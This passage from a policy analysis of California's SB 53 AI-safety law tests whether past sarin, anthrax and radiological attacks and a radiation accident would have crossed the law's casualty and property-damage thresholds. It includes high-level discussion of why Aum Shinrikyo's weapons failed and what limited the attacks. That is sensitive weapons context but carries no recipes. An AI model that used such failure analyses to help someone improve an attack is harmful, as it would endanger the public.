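These percentages surely overstate the harm among survivors as a whole. The 747 were only 12% of the survivors, and people who still feel ill have more reason to attend a health check. They reported their own symptoms, which no doctor verified, and nobody knows how much sarin each person had breathed. Tired eyes are also common once people reach their fifties. Numbness is harder to attribute to other causes, because doctors had found nerve damage in the limbs of some victims soon after the attack. A much smaller study, *Chronic neurobehavioral effects of Tokyo subway sarin poisoning*, tested 18 patients and 18 comparable people six to eight months after the attack. The patients did worse on a test of mental and manual speed, although most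 had not been close to death.

### Both attacks against the threshold

Except in the first row, the totals below use the death counts known at the time, seven in Matsumoto and twelve in Tokyo. The people who died years later were already included among the injured, so adding their deaths would count them twice.

| Reading | Matsumoto | More than 50? | Tokyo | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
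| Deaths-only | 8 | No | 14 | No |
| Strict, critical cases only | 7 + about 13 = about 20 | No | 12 + 17 = 29 | No |
| Strict, severe cases included | No separate figure | Probably not | 12 + 17 + 37 = 66 | Yes |
| Admission | 7 + 58 = 65 | Yes | 12 + 493 = 505 | Yes |
| Broad | 7 + 272 = 279 | Yes | 12 + 54 + 984 = 1,050 | Yes |

The figure of 13 critical cases in Matsumoto is an estimate. Suzuki, Kohno and colleagues (1997), in *Eighteen cases exposed to sarin in Matsumoto, Japan*, describe one hospital that admitted 18 patients, four of them in a critical state. If the other hospitals saw the same proportion, about 13 of the 58 patients were critical. The sample is small, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than three to change the result. Seven people died, so the total would exceed fifty only if at least 44 of the 58 patients had been in danger of death or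 had suffered lasting harm, and the medical follow-up gives no sign of that.

Whether the Matsumoto attack meets the threshold therefore depends on whether hospital admissions count. If they do, it fairly clearly qualifies, because both the count of 58 admissions and the National Academies' lower figure of 54 exceed fifty even without the dead. A court that took the strict reading would find that the attack fell far short.

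On the strict reading, whether the Tokyo attack passes the threshold depends on how many of the 37 severe cases count. The dead and the critical cases come to 29, or 31 at most with the two later deaths, so at least 20 of the 37 would have to qualify. Severe sarin poisoning usually means trouble breathing, convulsions or loss of consciousness, any of which can kill without prompt treatment, so most of the 37 were probably in real danger. Some patients may be counted twice, since a few classed as severe could have died later and also appear among the twelve dead. Even if all twelve were among the 54 critical and severe cases, the total would still be 54, above the threshold.

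The strict reading also covers lasting harm, for which the long-term studies matter more than the triage figures. Of the 271 people who answered the questionnaire in 2007, about 108 reported numbness. If sarin had permanently damaged the nerves of just 39 of them, adding the twelve dead would bring the total to fifty-one, even if no critical patients were counted. SB 53 doesn't specify whether psychiatric injury counts, but including it would add more. In 2009, 25.8% of the 302 people who answered, about 78, had scores that suggested post-traumatic stress. A screening score is not a diagnosis, and a court would want medical evidence for each person. Still, counting lasting harm makes it more likely that the Tokyo attack passes the threshold.

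The claim that Tokyo "would not count" holds only under a rule that counts deaths alone, or one that adds only the most critical patients and ignores everyone else with lasting damage. No enacted AI law has either rule. If hospital admission is the test for injury, St. Luke's alone admitted 111 patients, more than twice the threshold. Some of those admissions were probably precautionary, which is the usual weakness of counting them, but hospitals across the city admitted 493 people, so the total would exceed fifty even if 400 of them were excluded.

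The Tokyo attack should meet the single-incident requirement. Five people attacked five trains on the same morning under one order, and calling that five incidents would be perverse. If a court did so, the 66 dead, critical and severe cases would average about 13 per train, and the attack could fail on the strict reading. If hospital admissions counted, the 493 admissions would average nearly 99 per train, so at least one train would still meet the threshold. The Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks were nine months apart and had different targets. They would count as one incident only on the less natural reading of SB 53, in which the "incident" is the help with making the weapon. Even then, the combined deaths would total 22, far below the threshold.

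Neither attack came close to meeting the $1 billion property damage test. Sarin evaporates without destroying buildings or trains, and cleaning fifteen subway stations does not cost that much.

### Why so few people died

Asahara intended far more than fourteen deaths. In 1993 he told senior members to develop sarin because it was so deadly. By the end of 1994 the group had almost finished a plant for making it. The ministry's summary of the criminal cases, *その他の凶悪事件* ("Other serious crimes"), describes the plant as meant for killing large numbers of people indiscriminately.

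The most detailed account of what went wrong is Yuki, Hough and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. His team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. Their testimony has limits, since they were recalling events from more than fifteen years earlier and had reasons to play down their own part, but only they knew how the work had gone from day to day.

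The sarin itself was part of the reason so few people died. In *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo*, Chevrier recalls that when she heard the news, she did not believe it could be nerve gas, because "not enough people are dead". She later learned that the sarin was diluted, of poor quality and badly dispersed. Yuki and colleagues found that Aum had trouble throughout with getting the agent to its victims, and on the subway its members used an especially crude method. Most of the people on the five trains breathed too little sarin to be in danger.

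Haste made both problems worse. After the press reports of January 1995, Aum destroyed most of its sarin to hide the evidence. When fear of a police raid then led Asahara to order the subway attack, the chemists had to produce a new batch in a hurry. No one can know how many people a well-prepared attack would have killed, but Matsumoto gives a hint. There, with more time to prepare, the group killed seven people outright in a quiet residential area late at night.

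The medical response also saved lives, although it began badly. Ambulance crews and emergency doctors did not at first recognise nerve-agent poisoning. The police laboratory identified sarin by eleven o'clock, three hours after the attack, but the police did not tell hospitals, and doctors learned of it from television. Nobuo Yanagisawa, one of the physicians who had treated the Matsumoto victims, saw the symptoms on the news and alerted hospitals in Tokyo.

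Good treatment explains only a small part of the gap between what Asahara wanted and what happened. If all 54 critical and severe patients had died, the toll would have been about 66, still a tiny fraction of the passengers on those trains. But without effective care, the same sarin could have put the Tokyo attack over the fifty-casualty threshold even on the deaths-only reading. Under a rule that counts only deaths, whether an attack meets the threshold would depend partly on how good the nearest hospitals are.

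### The biological weapons that hurt nobody

Before and alongside its work on sarin, Aum tried to produce and spread botulinum toxin, which causes botulism, and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls this the most extensive biological weapons programme by any non-state group yet discovered. The best-known attempt was in the summer of 1993, when members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of the group's Tokyo headquarters. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The bacteria were probably a generally harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

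Aum spent years trying to make biological weapons and had the money to continue, so a lack of resources does not explain its failure. Danzig attributed the failure largely to a lack of practical skill. At the study's launch, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses, but both of the group's biological weapons came from bacteria. That inexperience was plainly a large obstacle in 1993, though whether an AI model could make up for it is a separate question.

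The biological programme caused no casualties on any reading of the threshold. Its foreseeable risk depends on how much the observer knew. Someone who knew which strain the sect was spraying from the roof would have expected no casualties, while someone who knew only that a rich and murderous sect was spraying anthrax over Tokyo should have expected a great many. SB 53 requires a risk to be foreseeable but does not state what the developer must know. A developer would more often know only what the second observer knew, because a user who believes that the bacteria are dangerous will describe them that way.

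### Hard to use, or nearly a success

Experts have drawn opposite lessons from Aum since 1995. Some think the case shows how hard these weapons are to use. Tucker, in *Toxic Terror*, judged that an ordinary bomb would probably have killed more people in the subway. He also warned of further attacks in *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, and Pilat replied in *Chemical and Biological Terrorism after Tokyo*, complaining of "a tendency to hype the threat". Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) make the sceptical case in most detail in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*. They treat the programme as an engineering project and blame its failures on fantastical thinking, bad leadership and a lack of planning. On this view, a group with less money and fewer scientists should do worse.

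The opposing view is that Aum came close. Tucker partly supports this view, since he also concluded that such weapons are within the technical reach of sophisticated terrorists. Aum did make a working nerve agent and killed people with it in two cities. It also kept trying after its failures, and a group that does so needs to succeed only once. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, stresses that the cult continued after repeated failed biological attacks. Yuki and colleagues likewise found that it persisted through repeated accidents and mistakes, and they compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty but some are loaded.

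The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. The sceptics are more convincing on biology, where Aum never got past the basic steps. On sarin the evidence favours the other side, because much of what limited the Tokyo attack was particular to that week in March: the lost stock, the rushed batch and the improvised delivery. The sceptics can fairly answer that groups like Aum will probably always be rushed, because they are paranoid and the police are usually after them. The plant also never worked as its designers intended. It leaked, and the contamination outside gave investigators some of their best evidence.

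Stern, in *Weapons of Mass Impact*, thought the danger was growing but still doubted that terrorists would use biological weapons to kill hundreds of thousands of people. Aum failed completely by that standard. The AI laws set a far lower threshold, and the group very probably met it in Tokyo with poor-quality sarin and a few days' preparation. Someone who knew about the plan and the quality of the sarin on the morning of 20 March might have doubted that fifty people would die, but would still have had strong reason to expect more than fifty in hospital.

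## The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing a lethal strain of anthrax to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five of them died, whereas the anthrax that Aum Shinrikyo sprayed over Tokyo in 1993 harmed nobody. Twenty-two casualties are too few to meet the fifty-casualty threshold on any reading of "serious injury". But the letters also contaminated dozens of buildings, and the damage exceeded $1 billion according to an FBI document, so the property test is a closer question here than for the attacks in Oregon and Japan.

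### Two mailings and their victims

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes two mailings. Two letters postmarked 18 September went to the news anchor Tom Brokaw at NBC and to the *New York Post*. At least one more probably went to American Media, a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, though nobody ever found it. Two letters postmarked 9 October went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy in Washington. All four recovered letters passed through the same postal centre near Trenton, New Jersey. The notes to the senators said, "We have this anthrax."

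Anthrax spores that enter the skin cause sores, which antibiotics usually cure. Spores that reach the lungs cause inhalational anthrax, which is far more dangerous. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) counts eleven cases of each form, and all five people who died had the inhalational form. Twelve of the 22 victims handled mail for a living, six others worked for media companies, and none was a senator or Senate aide. The remaining four were a seven-month-old baby who had visited ABC's offices, a bookkeeper in New Jersey, a hospital stockroom worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

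Postal workers were never targets, and before the attacks almost nobody thought they were at risk. According to Gottron's report to Congress, *The U.S. Postal Service Response to the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2002), experts had assumed that too few spores would leak from an envelope to make anyone ill. But spores leaked during sorting and spread to other mail. Four workers at the Brentwood postal centre in Washington developed inhalational anthrax, and two of them, Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, died. The first of the four to be suspected of having the disease worked in a part of the building that had not handled the Daschle letter, according to Dewan, Fry and colleagues' *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* (2002).

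The hospital worker, Kathy Nguyen, died after six days of illness. *Isolated Case of Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax, New York City, 2001* (Holtz, Ackelsberg and colleagues, 2003) describes a search of her belongings, workplace and journeys on public transport, but nobody identified the source. The Connecticut woman, Ottilie Lundgren, probably caught the disease from contaminated mail. *Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax in an Elderly Woman, Connecticut, 2001* (Griffith, Mead and colleagues, 2003) reports spores on four of the 13 sorting machines at her regional postal centre.

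### Twenty-two infections

Even if every infection counted as a serious injury, the total would be 22, which is 29 short of fifty-one. On the deaths-only reading, the total is five. On the strict reading, it is at least eleven, because there were eleven cases of inhalational anthrax, which is always life-threatening. A few skin cases might also qualify, such as that of a postal worker who had the bacterium in his blood.

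The number of hospital admissions lies between the strict and broad totals. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002) reports that hospitals admitted five of the six New Jersey patients, and at least three of those five had only the skin form. Adding those three to the eleven inhalational patients, who were almost certainly all admitted, gives a total of at least 14.

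The official count may have missed some people because it required laboratory evidence. Jernigan and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have treated some skin infections as spider bites. In March 2002 a laboratory worker processing samples for the investigation also caught skin anthrax. Including that case, the attack would meet the threshold only if investigators had missed another 28, which is hard to believe because health agencies in all fifty states were looking for cases.

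The Justice Department reports that another 31 people tested positive for exposure to spores. They were not ill, and even the broad reading requires some harm, so they do not count toward the fifty. Adding them to the 22 would wrongly bring the total to 53.

People hurt by the preventive antibiotics are harder to dismiss. Around 32,000 people began taking the drugs, and if just 29 had side effects that needed treatment, the broad total would reach 51. A court would probably not accept that a drug reaction is a serious injury or that it arose from the letters, and it would have to accept both to count these people.

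### The illness that antibiotics prevented

Of the 32,000 people who started antibiotics, officials advised about 10,300 to complete a sixty-day course. Jernigan and colleagues report no further cases among exposed people at the sites where this treatment had begun.

Ron Brookmeyer and Natalie Blades, statisticians at Johns Hopkins University, studied about 5,000 people at American Media and the postal centres in New Jersey and Washington, where eight people had developed inhalational anthrax. They estimated that there would have been nine more cases without antibiotics. *Without prophylactic antibiotics, anthrax cases among three groups might have doubled* (2002), from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises their work.

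That estimate depends heavily on how long the disease takes to appear, because antibiotics help most when they reach people before symptoms start. Brookmeyer and Blades assumed eleven days, the median in a 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Assuming fifteen days instead raised the estimated number of prevented cases to 26. Six postal workers whose exposure investigators could date fell ill after four to six days. These short delays are weak evidence for a low estimate, because antibiotics would have stopped many of the slower infections before anyone could observe them.

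Adding the prevented cases to the 22 real ones gives 31 or 48, both below the threshold. However, the model covered only about half of the people officials advised to take the sixty-day course, according to Scientific American, and it left out the Senate staff. An aide opened the Daschle letter on 15 October. Officials tested 625 people who may have been exposed in the building, and 28 had spores in their noses. Jernigan and colleagues think antibiotics "almost certainly averted disease in senate staff".

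If the estimate of 26 is right, three illnesses among those 28 people would have brought the broad total to 51. With the estimate of nine, it would have taken 20. The strict total would also have risen quickly, because all the extra cases in the model are inhalational. With 26 extra cases, 14 more among the Senate group would have been enough to meet the threshold. Without preventive antibiotics, the attack might well have met the casualty test.

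The speed of treatment seems to have mattered a great deal. In the Senate, police arrived within minutes of the aide opening the letter, and a first test was positive within 15 minutes. *The Public Health Response and Epidemiologic Investigation* (Hsu, Lukacs and colleagues, 2002) describes how doctors promptly gave antibiotics to everyone in the immediate area, and none of them fell ill. The same letter had gone through Brentwood a few days earlier. The Postal Service kept that building open until 21 October, two days after one of its workers entered hospital with suspected anthrax. The comparison is imperfect, since postal workers may have breathed in more spores.

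Prevented illness does not count towards realised harm, but it is relevant to foreseeable risk, because a developer judging a risk in advance cannot assume that victims will get antibiotics as quickly as the Senate staff did. Someone who knew of the plan in September 2001 might still have expected fewer than fifty casualties, because experts thought sealed letters were nearly harmless to the people who sorted them. That view would no longer be reasonable after 2001.

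### Where the billion-dollar figure comes from

The Justice Department counted 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms that spores had reached. Officials also found spores in seven of the 26 buildings they tested on Capitol Hill. Brentwood stayed closed for 26 months and the Trenton centre for almost 41.

In a Washington Post report of September 2005, *FBI probe of 2001 anthrax attacks yields no arrests; trail going cold*, Lengel wrote that an FBI document put the damage above $1 billion, "including cleanup costs", but did not explain what else the figure included. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) said the FBI estimated the cost of clean-up alone at $1 billion. This is probably the same figure described more narrowly, and it does not fit the more detailed estimates of clean-up costs.

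The National Research Council's *Reopening Public Facilities After a Biological Attack* (2005) gives several of the clean-up costs. The Environmental Protection Agency put the clean-up on Capitol Hill at about $27 million and that of the two large postal centres at about $200 million, which the agency's speaker thought was probably too low. Work at the State Department had cost about $10 million by late 2003, and decontaminating American Media's building cost well under $5 million. These total roughly $240 million. The Council also cites an estimate of "almost $1 billion", but this covers testing and prevention as well as clean-up.

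Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia made the most systematic estimate, listing the affected buildings and working out a cost for each type. Their total was about $320 million, including testing and the relocation of workers (CIDRAP, *NEWS SCAN*, 2012). *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks* (Zacchia and Schmitt, 2018) put medical costs at $177 million. The largest share was for people who sought preventive treatment with no sign of exposure.

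The largest figures are the Postal Service's own forecasts, which Gottron collected in February 2002. It expected to spend $1.2 billion that financial year, mainly on protecting its workers, and to lose $2 billion in revenue because people were sending less mail. It expected medical treatment, testing and clean-up to cost only $60 million in total, but Brentwood alone eventually cost $130 million, so these early forecasts deserve some caution.

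| Kind of cost | Estimate | Damage to, or loss of, property? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction | No overall figure | Yes |
| Clean-up, with testing and relocation | $320 million (Schmitt and Zacchia, in CIDRAP) | Mostly |
| Lost use of buildings | No overall figure | Arguable |
| Medical care and prevention | $177 million (Zacchia and Schmitt) | No |
| Protection against further attacks | $1.2 billion, forecast (Gottron) | No |
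| Lost postal revenue | $2 billion, forecast (Gottron) | Probably not |
| Criminal investigation | More than 600,000 hours of work (Department of Justice) | No |

### Whether cleaning a building repairs damage

The letters led to some physical destruction that clearly counts as property damage. NBC tore out contaminated parts of its offices, and one of its managers told the National Research Council, "When in doubt we gutted". Most of the other buildings were structurally sound, though, and their owners wanted them back as they were.

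Most clean-up costs should still count. A building that people cannot enter without risking a fatal infection is damaged in the ordinary sense, and the cost of repair is a common way to value damage. The structure of SB 53 also supports this view, because the law applies the property test to biological and radiological weapons, which often contaminate buildings without breaking anything. If contamination did not count as damage, the test would seldom apply in such cases, including radiological releases whose main cost is decontamination.

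A developer could reply that clean-up costs depend partly on the owner's choices. New York health officials thought NBC had done more than necessary. The National Research Council found that some of the government's clean-up costs were unnecessarily high because the teams lacked tested methods and accurate floor plans. A court might therefore count only reasonable costs. It might also exclude the cost of testing buildings that turned out to be clean, such as 19 of the 26 on Capitol Hill. Either approach would put the property damage below $320 million.

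It is harder to say whether "loss of" property covers lost use. The Postal Service still owned Brentwood while it stood empty, but got almost no benefit from it, and the phrase could cover that. It fits American Media's building even better, because the company moved its staff out in 2001 and never came back, and the building remained contaminated until 2004. But lost use would have to be worth $680 million to close the gap between $320 million and $1 billion. The two postal centres were closed for a combined 67 months, so that is about $10 million per building per month, far more than a mail-sorting building could plausibly rent for.

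Lost revenue would easily bring the total over SB 53's property-damage threshold if it counted, but the case for counting it is weak. SB 53 covers intangible property, and its exclusion for equity value would arguably be pointless unless the legislature thought other financial losses were included. However, a share is something a person owns, whereas money that customers have not yet spent on postage still belongs to them, not to the Postal Service. The forecast loss is also hard to attribute to the letters alone, since the economy was in recession in 2001.

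The $1.2 billion for protection is even harder to count as property damage. The largest item in a breakdown of the planned spending was $306.5 million for equipment to detect biological weapons in the mail, which would have protected against a future attack but not repaired any damage from the 2001 letters. Medical and police costs are not property damage at all.

The attack therefore most likely fails the property test, because the clean-up cost around a third of the required sum. It passes only if a court accepts the FBI's figure without a breakdown or counts lost income or preventive spending as property damage. SB 53 sets its threshold in today's money, and prices have risen by more than 80% since 2001, so the same clean-up would now cost nearly $600 million, still short of the threshold. A similar attack that contaminated twice as many large buildings would probably meet the test.

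### Letters posted three weeks apart

The Justice Department treats the mailings as two occasions, and a court applying the single-incident requirement could do the same. The mailings differed in their dates, targets and pattern of illness. The September letters caused eleven cases, nine of them skin infections, while seven of the eight cases linked to the October letters were inhalational. Investigators could not assign three other cases to either mailing.

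The letters should probably be counted as two incidents, because California's legislature dropped the wording that would have covered such a scheme. There is still a good case for counting them as one. They came from the same area, carried similar notes and contained the same strain, and the FBI believes that one person sent them all. They also look more like one attack than the Oregon restaurant poisonings do, because the sender acted on only two known occasions.

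The attack fails the casualty test whether the September and October mailings count as one incident or two. The distinction would matter for the property test only if the total cost were above $1 billion. Even then, dividing the cost would be difficult, because letters from both mailings went through the Trenton centre. Most of the clean-up cost seems to come from the October mailing, since the letters to the senators contaminated Brentwood and Capitol Hill. If the total were only a little above $1 billion, subtracting September's share could put October below the threshold.

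### Who sent the letters

The FBI's investigation lasted more than eight years. In 2002 it focused on Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland. The FBI later cleared him, and the government paid him $5.8 million to settle a lawsuit (Menzies 2024, *Statutory Vaccine*).

In 2007 investigators concluded from genetic tests that the spores descended from a single flask at the same institute. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher there, had created and maintained the batch. The Justice Department's case also relied on his late hours in the laboratory before each mailing and on a possible motive, since his life's work appeared to be heading for failure. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment. The department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone (*Justice Department and FBI Announce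 Formal Conclusion of Investigation*).

No court tested that finding. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011. It agreed with the FBI that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax. It also found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from Ivins's flask but did not prove it, though the Justice Department had called the match conclusive. The committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that its case had never relied on science alone.

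The committee did not decide whether Ivins was guilty. There is also doubt about whether he could have made the spores. Menzies notes that Henry Heine, a microbiologist, testified in 2010 that producing so many would have taken too much work for them to have come from the institute. If the FBI is right, the sender was a career anthrax specialist with access to a government laboratory, and "expert-level assistance" from an AI model would have added little to what he already knew. Otherwise, nobody knows how much skill or help the sender had.

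## Radiological attacks and the accident used to estimate their effects

A radiological weapon exposes people to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon gets its force from a chain reaction of splitting atoms, which only a few materials can sustain. Caesium-137, which hospitals and industry use widely, is highly radioactive but cannot sustain this reaction. The best-known radiological weapon is the "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The definition in the National Academies' *Countering Urban Terrorism in Russia and the United States* (2006) also covers hiding a radioactive source near people and sabotaging a nuclear facility.

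No deliberate release of radioactive material has clearly met the fifty-casualty threshold. Attackers have rarely used such material, so planners estimate its effects from computer models and a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil. Like the anthrax letters, a radiological release can make buildings unusable without structural damage, so the property test may matter more than the casualty test.

### What the incident databases show

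*Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) reports twelve attacks with radioactive material in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2018. None killed or injured anyone, and ten involved monazite, a weakly radioactive mineral.

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used a different database and counted 57 radiological events between 1990 and 2020, partly because that database includes plots and threats. Again nobody died, but there were 50 injuries. Even if all 50 injuries had been serious and had come from a single attack, the total would have been one short of the threshold.

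Both databases leave out attacks by states, and the one with 57 events also leaves out crimes without an ideological motive, so some of the worst known injuries are missing. Johnston's *Zheleznodorozhny criminal radiological act, 1995* describes a caesium source hidden in a Russian driver's truck, where it irradiated him for five months. Johnston's *Guangzhou radiological assault, 2002* describes a Chinese nuclear scientist who hid radioactive pellets in a business rival's hospital office for about ten weeks, probably exposing the rival's colleagues too. If more than fifty of them needed treatment, this little-known crime would meet the threshold on the broad reading.

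### The caesium in a Moscow park

In November 1995 the Chechen rebel commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television reporter where to find a container of caesium-137 in Moscow. The reporter dug it out of the snow in Izmailovsky Park. Basayev said the Kremlin should regard it as his contribution to "disarmament", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Radioactive Material Uncovered In Moscow Park*.

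The Independent reported that the container gave off at least 30 times the normal background radiation. Officials said it was not particularly dangerous to life, but they still used sensors throughout the city to look for high radiation levels. According to PBS's *Izmailovsky Park*, the package weighed 32 kilograms, but the CIA thought it probably held only a little caesium.

Nobody was hurt, so the total is zero on every reading. The incident was closer to a threat than an attack, since nobody opened the container and Basayev revealed its location himself. There was some foreseeable risk, because a passer-by could have opened the container without knowing what it was, but it held so little caesium that fifty casualties would have been unlikely.

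### The polonium poisoning in London

Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died in a London hospital in November 2006 after someone poisoned him with radioactive polonium-210. He was the only target, but the poisoner left traces of polonium across the city, including in parts of two hospitals and several hotels, restaurants and offices, according to the Health Protection Agency's *Polonium-210*. Officials considered fifty locations contaminated, according to Gill's *Decontamination of polonium traces from Litvinenko case presented a mammoth task*. Eleven were contaminated enough to endanger health, according to *Epidemiology of internal contamination with polonium-210 in the London incident, 2006* (2011). British Airways contacted 33,000 passengers who had flown on contaminated planes, the environmental news site edie reported.

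More than 700 people in Britain were tested for polonium. *120 test positive in poison probe*, a news report archived by News Sniffer, gives results for the first 596, of whom 120 showed traces and 13 had a level that posed some risk to health. The Health Protection Agency thought even these levels were unlikely to cause illness in the short term and called the long-term risk very small.

The poisoning therefore caused one death and no other clear injury. Contamination is not an injury, just as exposure to anthrax spores without illness is not, so the 120 people with traces are not counted here. Including them would put the poisoning well over the threshold. If only the 13 people at some risk were counted as injured, the total would be 14.

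The clean-up was large but very probably fell short of the $1 billion property test. The fifty locations would have had to cost an average of $20 million each to reach it, and most of them posed no danger to health.

### The Goiânia accident

The people involved in the Goiânia accident did not intend to harm anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) describes how a private radiotherapy clinic moved out of its building around the end of 1985 and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137 without telling the regulator. In September 1987 two people took the radioactive part, hoping to sell it for scrap, and broke it open at home.

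A junkyard owner bought the pieces and noticed that the material inside glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look, and several families received fragments the size of rice grains. Some people smeared the powder on their skin or ate with it on their hands. When they fell ill, doctors suspected food poisoning or a skin disease. The authorities learned the cause about two weeks after the theft, when one of the victims linked the illnesses to the capsule and took what was left of it to the health department.

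Four people died within four weeks of entering hospital, one of them a six-year-old girl. Twenty people, including those four, needed hospital treatment, and 28 suffered radiation burns. Officials checked about 112,000 people and found 249 with caesium on or in their bodies. They referred 129 of these for medical care because the caesium was inside them.

The material contaminated 85 houses, and officials evacuated 200 people from 41 of them. Workers demolished seven houses, dug up topsoil and took away 3,500 cubic metres of waste, more than 275 lorry loads. The waste must stay isolated for 300 years, according to *Goiania's Legacy* by the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA). The IAEA blamed the large volume on very strict clean-up limits, which officials had set under political and public pressure.

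An attack that caused the same harm would have fallen short of the threshold on every reading except the broad one. The strict total is at most 32, which assumes that all 28 people with burns had lasting harm and that none of them died. The broad total is harder to determine. The IAEA gives both 46 and 62 as the number of people who took a drug to clear caesium from the body, and the threshold lies between them. Doctors referred 129 people for care, so more than fifty probably received some treatment, but one could argue that caesium in the body is not an injury if it causes no symptoms.

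| Reading | Moscow, 1995 | London, 2006 | Goiânia, 1987 (accident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths-only | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strict | 0 | 1 | 4 to 32 |
| Admission | 0 | 1 to 14 | 20 |
| Broad | 0 | 1 to 14 | 46 to 129, probably over 50 |
| Property test | Not met | Very probably not met | Probably not met |

The property result for Goiânia is an estimate. If all the damage had been to the 85 contaminated houses, it would have had to average nearly $12 million per house to reach the property-damage threshold, and the houses were in one of the poorer parts of the city.

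Estimates of a dirty bomb's effects based on the Goiânia accident probably overstate the injuries and understate the cost. The worst-hit victims handled the caesium for days, whereas a bomb would spread it thinly over many people who would soon leave the area. A bomb in a business district would also contaminate buildings worth far more than the houses and junkyards of Goiânia.

### What a dirty bomb might do to a city

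The most detailed published estimates come from Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US government. In 2017 its researchers modelled a dirty bomb in Lower Manhattan, and in 2018 they repeated the exercise with much less material. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes both studies in *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019). A later GAO presentation gives the number of people evacuated.

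| Estimate | Larger source | Smaller source |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |
| People evacuated | 195,000 | 102,000 |
| Deaths caused by the evacuation | About 1,500 | About 800 |
| Loss to the US economy | About $30 billion | About $24 billion |

*Economic Impacts of a Radiological Dispersal Device* (Vargas and Trost, 2020) bases its results on many assumptions. It assumes typical weather, a very well prepared city, and clean-up teams that have everything they need. Even so, recovery takes ten years. The bomb's blast kills or seriously injures some people at once, but the radiation does not. Tourists stay away as they did after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, and businesses move as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

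In Sandia's two scenarios, using over 90% less material reduced the estimated economic loss by only 20%, because most of the loss came from people avoiding the area. The estimates are therefore sensitive to how frightened people would be. *Litvinenko poisoning caused limited public concern* (King's College London, 2007) describes a survey that found Londoners fairly calm after the poisoning, with many comparing the case to a spy story. A bomb aimed at the public would surely frighten them more, but the survey is a reason not to assume panic. But an expert GAO consulted thought the New York cost estimate was too low for most cities, because New York is unusually well prepared and many of its buildings have replaceable outer walls. Sandia gave no range of uncertainty for either scenario.

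Whether such an attack would meet the casualty threshold depends mainly on the evacuation deaths. SB 53 requires deaths "arising from" a single incident, and people who die because they had to flee a contaminated district arguably fit that wording. A developer could object that officials chose to order the evacuation, but courts often hold that a person who creates a danger is responsible for harm from a reasonable attempt to escape it. The estimated number of deaths is weaker than the legal argument, because Sandia based it on Fukushima, where the evacuation followed an earthquake and a tsunami, and the death rate in New York could be much lower. However, the rate would have to be about thirty times lower for the larger bomb to cause fewer than fifty-one deaths.

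The $30 billion is lost economic output, mostly lost business, so it cannot be compared directly with the $1 billion in the property test. The model also treats government spending on recovery as a gain in output, which offsets some of the damage that would count under the property test.

The physical work in the scenario is a better guide. Workers would have to resurface streets, strip roofs and clean or replace the walls of many large buildings. In 2019 an accident with a small amount of radioactive material at an American hospital cost $150 million for one building, according to GAO. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, put the damage at $156 million, including the disruption of more than 80 research programmes. Seven buildings at a similar cost would take the total past $1 billion. If clean-up counts as repairing property, as it probably does, the Manhattan scenario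 would very likely meet the property test with either amount of material.

American agencies have a similar disagreement about which harms should count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets security rules for radioactive materials, considers only early deaths and direct injuries from radiation. In *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), GAO asked Congress to consider requiring the commission to consider economic and social damage too. The Department of Homeland Security's office for such weapons already does. It thinks a dirty bomb is unlikely to cause any direct radiation casualties but could do severe economic damage. A developer that assessed radiological risk only by counting expected casualties could therefore miss economic damage, the more likely way for an attack to meet the threshold.

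### Cancers that appear years later

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers only injuries that a large enough dose reliably causes, such as burns. Smaller doses may cause no symptoms but slightly raise the chance of cancer years later. Cancer is a serious injury even on the strict reading, because it threatens life. SB 53 sets no time limit, so a cancer that appears twenty years after an attack could in principle count. A higher chance of cancer is much harder to describe as an injury, since most people whose risk rises will never fall ill because of the release.

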